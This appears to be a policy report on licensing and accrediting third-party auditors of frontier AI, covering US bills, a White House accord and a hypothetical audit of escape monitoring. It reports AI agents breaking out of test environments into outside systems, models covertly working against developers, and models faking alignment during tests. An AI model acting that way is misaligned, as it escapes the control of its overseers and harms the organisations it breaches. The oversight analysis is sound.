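# Accrediting Third-Party Auditors of Frontier AI: Licensing, Access, Independence and Release Speed

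## What it means to accredit an AI auditor

An authority accredits an AI auditor by formally recognizing that the auditor is competent and independent enough to do a defined kind of audit. This report covers third-party audits of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built a company's systems nor relies on them examines the company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria.

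Accreditation works as a chain of trust. An authority examines and accredits an auditor, which then examines a developer and writes a report. The report's readers might include a hospital considering buying the developer's model, an insurer pricing a policy or a government department, and they act on it without repeating the work. They have not seen the evidence, and most could not judge it if they had. They have probably never heard of the auditor either, so their confidence in the report depends on somebody competent having checked the auditor first.

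People proposed AI audits before there was a profession to carry them out. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that the field had a handful of reputable firms and no established rules for their work, although New York City and several other jurisdictions already required some companies to commission audits. The founders of the new group, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme for auditors. Three years later, Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors were a key part of plans to control frontier AI, but that the systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

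### Kinds of check and kinds of recognition

Frontier developers do much of their own safety testing, and these internal checks are the most common kind. A developer can also contract an outside specialist to do work mainly for its own use. After the agent incidents of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers debug models during training, though it will also publish findings. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, which is much closer to a third-party check. Both organisations have agreements with OpenAI, so a contract alone does not determine whether a check is third-party. Whom the work is for and whether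 the developer can alter the conclusions matter more.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit often uses evaluations as evidence, alongside documents, system logs and interviews, and ends in a judgement against criteria. Certification is a further step in which the auditor states that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation applies to the auditor itself.

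The criteria chosen for an audit limit what it can establish. In 2020 Pymetrics, a company that sold AI hiring software, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its algorithm. According to Semafor, they found that it selected roughly equal proportions of men and women and of different racial groups. The audit did not show that the algorithm picked the best candidates, which is presumably what employers most want to know.

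Official admission of auditors can be more or less strict. Registration puts an auditor on a public list, which is weak evidence of competence if anyone who files the right form can join. Designation recognises an auditor's demonstrated expertise but still lets others offer the same service. Licensing goes further and prohibits firms from doing the work without a licence.

### An invented audit

Larkfield is an imaginary developer that tests AI agents in sealed-off computer environments. These agents are models that act through software tools over many steps. Osterby is an imaginary auditor.

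A safety framework is a developer's published rules for identifying severe risks and deciding when to train, use or release a model. In its framework, Larkfield claims that its monitoring catches agents that try to reach outside systems during tests. Nobody could audit that claim as written, because no particular result would make it false. The two firms therefore agree on criteria from an outside standard before work starts. Monitoring must cover every test environment and flag at least 95% of attempts to get out, and a staff member must look at each flag within an hour.

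Osterby then gathers evidence. It obtains a list of Larkfield's 40 test environments, checks billing records for any missing from the list, and picks 12 of them itself. It evaluates Larkfield's newest agent to learn which escape techniques the agent can manage, then uses those techniques to stage 200 escape attempts. Its staff read the logs and interview the people who answer the alarms at night.

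The monitoring flags 181 of the 200 attempts, or 90.5%, which is below the criterion. Of the 19 misses, 16 are in two environments that a supplier runs, where the monitoring flags only 14 of 30 attempts. In the ten environments that Larkfield runs itself, it flags 167 of 170, about 98%. In Osterby's opinion, the monitoring meets the criteria in Larkfield's own environments but not in the supplier's.

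Larkfield objects that the supplier's environments were never meant to be in scope. If Osterby had given way, the same monitoring would have passed at 98%, and every sentence of the report would still have been true. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers can mistake narrow findings for a broader endorsement of a system.

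The published report contains the criteria, the method of choosing the 12 environments, the results, the exception and Larkfield's reply. Osterby leaves out the escape techniques that worked and lists what it did not examine, such as whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. An insurer can now decline to cover losses from supplier-run tests until Osterby has retested them.

If nobody has accredited Osterby, the insurer may still be unable to tell whether a good report reflects strong controls or a weak audit. A less skilled auditor would have staged cruder escapes, the monitoring would have caught more of them, and Larkfield would have received a better report. The insurer also cannot tell whether Osterby helped design the monitoring a year earlier. An accrediting authority would check Osterby's competence and conflicts of interest beforehand, could inspect its working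 files afterwards, and could withdraw the accreditation.

### Why disclosure alone is not enough

A cheaper remedy would be to make developers publish more about their models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and supported rules that require publication. But they framed their advice as "trust but verify", and paired disclosure with third-party evaluation and legal protection for evaluators. They reasoned that outside evaluators can reveal information beyond what developers choose to disclose.

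Some of the evidence is unsuitable for publication. Anthropic argued this when it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company said that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors and that other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It chose instead to show outsiders the evidence in return for their reasoned conclusions, and it compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The argument deserves some suspicion because developers have reasons to favour secrecy. But the concern about malicious actors is hard to dismiss, since Osterby could not publish its working escape methods either.

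Most readers also lack the expertise to use technical evidence such as logs of 200 staged escapes, which would be of little use to a hospital, for example. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include being able to notice when a test itself has failed, for example because the model pretended to share its developer's aims. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, summarised in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, call for specialists in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health and physical safety. Desai also distinguished technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and internal controls. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything, in her view, so an accreditation would have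 to specify the kind of audit it covers.

Developers also have a stake in the result. A company that writes its own disclosures chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, and the National Law Review observed that it may have enormous financial incentives to release a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks. Hiring an outside evaluator reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they are careful about what they say because they want developers to give them access again.

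### Why demand rose in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro reported that the disclosure prompted a series of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counted four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported a State Department spokesman's account that a model Anthropic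 was testing submitted visa applications in October.

These were failures of containment as well as of model behaviour. The developers had built the test environments and were responsible for monitoring them, and a model's published test scores would not have warned an outsider. This is a reason for outsiders to examine a company's controls in addition to its models.

The heads of the leading companies then committed to independent scrutiny. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations welcomed the pledges in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter set conditions, including that developers should not own or govern the evaluators and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Jefferson Public Radio later counted over 200 signatures on the letter. By then, nearly 30 countries had supported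 a joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluation.

The incidents sped up a movement that had already begun. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body for testing models before release, and traces them to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. In a spring survey, about three in four Californians had said the government should require testing of advanced models.

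People who agree that someone should audit frontier AI still disagree about who should do it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long been interested in AI risk. Without published criteria for competence and independence, it is hard to say whether such ties should disqualify an evaluator.

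### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking into systems.
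2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gave the purpose as greater confidence among companies, customers and the public. The wording of the third layer may be too weak to achieve this. In the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the developer decides what is intended. If Larkfield had intended to catch 60% of escape attempts, an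 auditor following only this wording could have given it a favourable opinion.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. The National Law Review noted that it contains no penalties and no government certification process, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The accord also doesn't provide for accreditation, since the signatories named no auditors and set no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish results, and gave the government no role in selecting or approving auditors. Desai concluded that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, but this would leave the companies under audit writing the criteria.

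The National Law Review found these omissions understandable in a short voluntary document. It also saw merit in the design, because a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. People who favour audits disagree about how much compulsion would help. Bauer-Kahan fears that testing could become a performance for the public and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy warned, in the same Jefferson Public Radio report, that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. California has nonetheless enacted laws on standards for verifiers and a registry of evaluators, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put testing requirements into federal law.

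The White House task force that follows up the accord had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed dates with the companies, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carried a description of the accord as still nonbinding. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls under audit, and none of the listed dates concerns the auditor's qualifications.

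## How an auditor would be registered, designated or licensed

American lawmakers have written five bills on who may audit an AI developer. California enacted two of them, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, and legislators introduced the other two in New York (S10373) and in Congress (the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925).

The texts differ most on whether the duty to undergo an audit or the system for admitting auditors should come first. Two California laws each set up a way of admitting auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Illinois requires yearly audits but has no system for admitting auditors. New York's bill would start with audits by almost anyone the developer chooses and add accreditation later. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors for the largest developers and let somewhat smaller ones hire an unlicensed firm.

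California's legislators put independent audit requirements into a series of AI bills before the state had a way to decide who could perform the audits. Amendments removed the requirements from some bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another. No such requirement had become law by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a field and had no standards or professional discipline. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit.

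The same committee had been less patient a year earlier. When the Business Software Alliance called AI auditing immature, the staff replied in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) that many auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had required audits of hiring software. This suggests that requiring audits can lead firms to start offering them. But checking hiring software for bias takes different skills from testing whether an AI agent can escape a sealed environment, so the precedent may not apply to frontier models.

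### California's registry: AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Earlier versions of the definition covered only audits that a state statute required, so the registration rule would have applied to very few audits. Osterby's hypothetical audit of Larkfield would probably count under the final wording, because Larkfield made its monitoring claim in its safety framework, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

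The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from the California news organisation's database of bills, requires an applicant to supply:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims about its accuracy or reliability.

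The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the information. It does not have to test the applicant's competence, and the law gives it no ground to refuse a complete application. AB 1405 therefore prohibits auditing without registration, as a licensing law would, but its entry requirements are those of a public list. An earlier version was stricter on paper, requiring a procedure detailed enough for a third party to judge the auditor's methods and documents to substantiate the auditor's claims.

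Most of the law's safeguards apply after registration. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, assign people with the necessary expertise, describe the limits of each audit and keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. But the auditor delivers its report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. If Osterby staged weak escape attempts, its own employees and Larkfield's would be best placed to notice. The law protects whistleblowers at Osterby, but Larkfield would have little reason to complain about a test it passed easily.

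A licensed accountant or accounting firm must register, but satisfies the law's rules on report contents, competence and independence by following the accounting profession's own rules. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The board had objected to a 2025 version of the bill, predicting inconsistent audits and overlapping supervision, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The exemption reduces the overlap, and it makes some sense because accountants already work under enforceable rules about evidence and conflicts of interest. However, an accounting licence is not evidence of skill in testing AI agents, so the public would depend on each firm to recognise when it needs outside specialists.

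Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors who take jobs with the companies they audit. The bill as introduced in February 2025 barred an auditor from accepting a job with an audited company within 12 months of completing the audit. The final text bars an individual from seeking, negotiating for or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit". An Osterby employee could finish the audit on a Friday and apply to Larkfield on the Monday, even if she had known throughout that Larkfield was hiring. The final text keeps a 12-month rule for people who move from the company to the auditor, but only if they had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, whatever the auditor is examining.

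In the only cost estimate, from August 2025, the Government Operations Agency told the California Senate Committee on Appropriations that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, depending partly on the complexity of the online platform. That estimate was for an earlier version of the scheme, which would have started in 2027. The agency may charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split an annual cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep out small nonprofits and university groups. The agency could charge less, but the state would then have to pay the rest.

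### California's designated verifiers: SB 813

SB 813 creates a more selective status. Any AI auditor may apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), but auditors can work without it. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending it. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

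An applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents the agency can use to verify the application. The enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO by its "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the measures for doing so. When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider whether an applicant can do this, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the audited company's control. These are only topics to consider, so the agency will decide how much expertise is enough.

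The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Newsom has separately convened an expert group that was due to report in November 2026. It is unclear whether the group met that date.

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation must consider failures to follow standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, but none of these leads automatically to removal. A designated IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require it to report what its audits found.

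The bill was originally much stronger. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. For example, if a certified Larkfield agent had wiped a hospital's records, the court would have presumed that Larkfield had taken reasonable care, and the hospital would have had to rebut that presumption.

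Legislators dropped the presumption and then proposed a standards commission. In the June 2026 version, its seven members would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have assessed systems against the advanced standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission or advanced standards. It directs the agency to draw on criteria that other bodies have already published.

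Only one sentence of the legal reward remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This applies whether or not the developer passed and whether or not the auditor was a designated IVO. Larkfield could cite Osterby's audit as a sign of care, but the hospital could cite the same audit against Larkfield if Osterby had reported the weak monitoring and Larkfield had not fixed it.

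The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. It would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because any designated body's certificate would have had the same effect in court. The final clause weakens both incentives. A developer may still want an IVO's report for customers or insurers, but California law adds little incentive to get one.

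### Audit duties in Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires companies that develop large foundation models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year, from 2028, to audit their compliance with the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled he would sign the bill and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act describe SB 315 as a state statute.

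The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", list its staff, disclose conflicts of interest and have its lead auditor sign the result. But no Illinois authority decides beforehand whether a firm is competent, so there is no approval to withdraw if the firm does poor work. State officials can read the reports, so they may notice a weak audit afterwards. A completed audit fulfils the developer's yearly duty, and the California analysis mentions no further legal benefit.

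The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes, would deal with the shortage of qualified auditors by phasing in accreditation. It would require a large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. Until the end of 2028 the developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. The state office that administers New York's frontier AI law would have to adopt accreditation rules by 1 July 2028. From 1 January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work, which would leave the office six months to examine applicants and accredit enough verifiers.

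The office could accredit a verifier only if its staff collectively had expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The verifier would also have to show that it can handle conflicts of interest. The bill leaves the office to design the application and set the grounds and procedure for revocation. It would also let the office prohibit a verifier's employees from working for frontier developers for some time after they leave, a kind of rule that California's legislators weakened.

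Completing the review would not protect a developer from lawsuits, and it would carry some risk because the verifier must report whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with what it found. A developer that failed to hire a verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, late in a two-year session, so he would need to reintroduce it in January 2027 if it had not passed by then.

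### The federal licence

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan as co-sponsor. It would lapse if Congress did not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
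- A large frontier developer has also, over the previous 36 months, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A developer reaches a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A new company that had spent $15 billion and earned $1 billion would stay in the middle tier, no matter how capable its models were. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

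Large developers would have to hire a third party to audit their compliance with their own safety frameworks every year. The wording on the audit report closely follows the Illinois bill. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but would not need a licence or advance approval.

Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the controls are adequate. In the compliance audit, Osterby would check whether Larkfield had kept the promises in its framework. As an IVO, it would also judge whether a promise to catch 95% of escape attempts was good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months, and its assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally.

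The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license auditors. Applicants must submit a plan covering their benchmarks and methods, how they will keep these up to date with the technology, how they will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, which subcontractors they will use, and the qualifications of everyone involved. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on each licensing decision.

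The Under Secretary would have to make two findings before granting a licence. The first is that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. This is broader than independence from one client, and a firm that earns most of its income from developers may find it hard to show. The second is that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No auditor could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because only the developer can install the controls an auditor recommends. The Under Secretary would presumably read it more loosely.

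The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of specified kinds. If an IVO expected a model to bring $50 billion of benefits a year and put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year and the mitigation would be acceptable. Few evaluators are trained to estimate the benefits, and the probability of the disaster would be close to a guess.

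A developer that received a good assessment would have met its duty and avoided penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but the bill would not presume that it had taken reasonable care or protect it from lawsuits. The bill would, however, protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

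### When an IVO would lose its licence

The bill lists six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Five concern the IVO's own conduct or methods:

1. Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. It departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
4. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
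5. It fails to meet its duties under the Act.

The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. The failure must not result from any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

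Suppose Larkfield has grown into the top tier and Osterby holds a licence. Osterby reports the weak monitoring in the supplier's test environments and recommends a repair that would work. Larkfield ignores the advice, an agent escapes through the same gap, and the Under Secretary finds the mitigation inadequate. Osterby keeps its licence, which it would have lost if it had accepted Larkfield's objection and left those environments out. In this case the rule gives the auditor a good reason to be rigorous and to refuse when a client asks for softer wording.

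But suppose that Larkfield makes the repair and an agent escapes anyway, using a technique that no evaluator knew about during the audit. Osterby cannot then argue that it reported the weakness and Larkfield ignored its advice. If the Under Secretary again finds the mitigation inadequate, Osterby loses its licence even if it met the professional standard of the time, because the bill does not make that a defence.

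This would affect which clients an IVO wants. Suppose each ordinary client carries a 2% yearly chance of a failure that no competent auditor could have foreseen. An IVO with five such clients has about a 10% chance each year of losing its licence, and all five contracts, without having made a mistake. Replacing one of them with a developer whose unusual models carry a 10% chance raises the figure to about 17%. The IVO would either charge that developer far more or turn it away. The developer would still face daily penalties for not having an IVO, so it might improve its controls to attract one. It might also end up with whichever IVO was least worried about losing its licence.

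An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. The bill partly limits this tactic by requiring that the recommended corrections be adequate and that the IVO give a signed opinion on the developer's response within seven days of receiving it. If the IVO later concludes that one of its findings no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, and a weakness identified in that report can count in its defence. The IVO therefore has some reason to admit a mistake quickly, although the admission could also be evidence that its first assessment was deficient.

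Immunity from lawsuits is a reason to keep some version of the strict rule. An ordinary auditor might be sued for negligence, but an IVO would be protected even if its carelessness had contributed to a disaster, so the threat of losing its licence would be its main incentive to be careful. The Under Secretary could also apply the rule moderately. The test weighs anticipated benefits against risks, so a disaster would not by itself prove that the mitigation had been unacceptable, and regulations could limit the judgement to what was knowable at the time. Without such a limit, the rule would encourage IVOs to be rigorous with existing clients but discourage them from accepting the developers that most need examination.

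### The licensing office and state law

The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, after public notice and comment. The same deadline applies to minimum requirements for safety frameworks and to criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant.

The bill does little to create the office that would do this work. One line in its definitions establishes the post of Under Secretary, to be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill does not require Senate confirmation, authorise money for the office or give it special powers to hire technical staff. The only fees it provides for would cover the cost of registering developers. California expected to spend at least $5 million a year on a registry that does not test competence, and examining an applicant's methods and independence would take more expert work. An earlier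 draft, the Great American AI Act, gave licensing to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Late licensing would also delay the audits, because very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take them on. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence another six months, the requirement would begin about two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for it to begin.

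State audit laws could lose their force much sooner. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing and verification of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause is aimed at. The word "new" leaves room for dispute about laws already in force. On the sponsors' reading, though, Illinois could no longer require its yearly audits, and New York could not impose the duty in S10373. The clause has no delayed start date, but the federal compliance audit would begin a year after enactment, so there could be a year with no compulsory audits.

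California's two laws have a better chance of surviving because they regulate auditors or offer a voluntary status. But AB 1405 could become much less useful for frontier AI, because it covers audits of controls that state law makes necessary. If the federal act displaced SB 53, Larkfield's monitoring might no longer be such a control. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set conditions for the AI their governments buy.

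### The five texts compared

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | New York S10373 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage reached** | Signed September 2026 | Signed September 2026 | Passed May 2026; sponsors of the FRONTIER Act call it a statute | Introduced May 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |
| **Who needs admission** | Anyone doing covered audits, from 2029 | Nobody; designation is voluntary | Nobody | Verifiers, from 2029 | IVOs for very large developers |
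| **What the applicant submits** | Business details, credentials and operating procedure | Qualifications, methods and supporting documents | Nothing | Left to rules due by July 2028 | Detailed plan covering methods, corrections, staff and subcontractors |
| **Who decides, and on what basis** | Government Operations Agency; no competence test | Same agency; criteria due by January 2028 | No admitting authority | State office; expertise and handling of conflicts | Under Secretary of Commerce; independence and an adequate plan |
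| **What ends admission** | Violation of the law, after notice and a chance to correct it | Procedures due by January 2028 | Not applicable | Left to the rules | Six compulsory grounds, including inadequate safeguards on verified models |
| **Must developers use the auditor?** | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, every year | Very large developers must retain an IVO; all large developers need a yearly audit, for which no licence is required |
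| **What a completed audit earns the developer** | No stated legal benefit | Relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit | Fulfils the yearly duty | Fulfils the yearly duty | Fulfils the duty; only the IVO gets immunity |

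## Who should accredit and oversee the auditors

Legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Washington all gave a government office the job of admitting auditors. Others would divide the work differently. Any arrangement must settle who writes the standard, who examines the developer, and who deals with examiners who do poor work. The table compares four designs. International accreditation already operates in many industries, while the other three are still mostly proposals for AI.

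| | Regulatory market | Industry-funded body | Public overseer | International accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standard** | Government sets outcomes; verifiers choose methods | The body, under federal oversight | The overseer sets rules for audits, with government approval | International standards committees |
| **Who examines developers** | Licensed private verifiers competing for clients | The body, with federal agencies and some outside auditors | Private auditors | Accredited certification firms |
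| **Who disciplines the examiner** | Government, through the licence | Whichever federal agency oversees the body | The overseer, by revoking accreditation or other means | The national accreditation body |
| **Where it is most likely to break** | Verifiers try to please their few clients | The examiner depends on developers for money and access | The overseer cannot judge the quality of an audit | The certificate covers procedures and says little about the model |

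### Competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out the idea of a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and have since revised it, most recently for a law journal in 2026. Their 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, begins by arguing that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. It says industry committees have more of this knowledge, but voters cannot hold them to account. As an example, Hadfield and Clark cite an international technical report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures for discrimination, a matter that courts and legislatures normally settle.

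Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government would set the required outcome and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, but they could choose on cost and efficiency and switch if they were unhappy. Hadfield and Clark argue that developers could not shop for lower quality, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcome would risk losing its licence.

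In one proposed example, on biological weapons, a government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. It would then appoint an expert group to decide which companies' methods give high confidence that a model won't help non-state actors make certain toxins. The group would start with little more than that general principle and add more specific requirements, perhaps including numerical ones, as it reviewed the companies' work.

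The strongest argument for this design is that it would draw investment into oversight. AI companies spend billions on making models more capable, and nobody spends anything comparable on tools for overseeing them. If developers had to buy oversight, engineers could leave AI companies to start testing firms, and investors could back several methods without knowing which would work. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government department could take such risks, even if it managed to hire the engineers.

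The market could also cross borders without a treaty. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition software for unequal treatment. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the jury method, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the firms that inspect only training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country sets its own targets.

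*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, describes a milder version in which companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot of this kind the following month. Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that a bill in Ohio would give developers verified by an IVO the presumption of reasonable care that California's legislators dropped. Andrew Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield's academic CV (2026) lists her as a senior adviser to Fathom since 2025, so the two main schools of thought on regulatory markets are less separate than they look.

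### Scholl's objection

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers will compete on speed and cost and that safety will suffer. In Scholl's account, developers want as little oversight as possible. In most markets customers push for more, since the buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down. But many of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not the developer's customers, and some customers would take a light check as a sign that the company was concentrating on features. A verifier that goes beyond the legal minimum therefore adds cost that hardly anyone will pay for.

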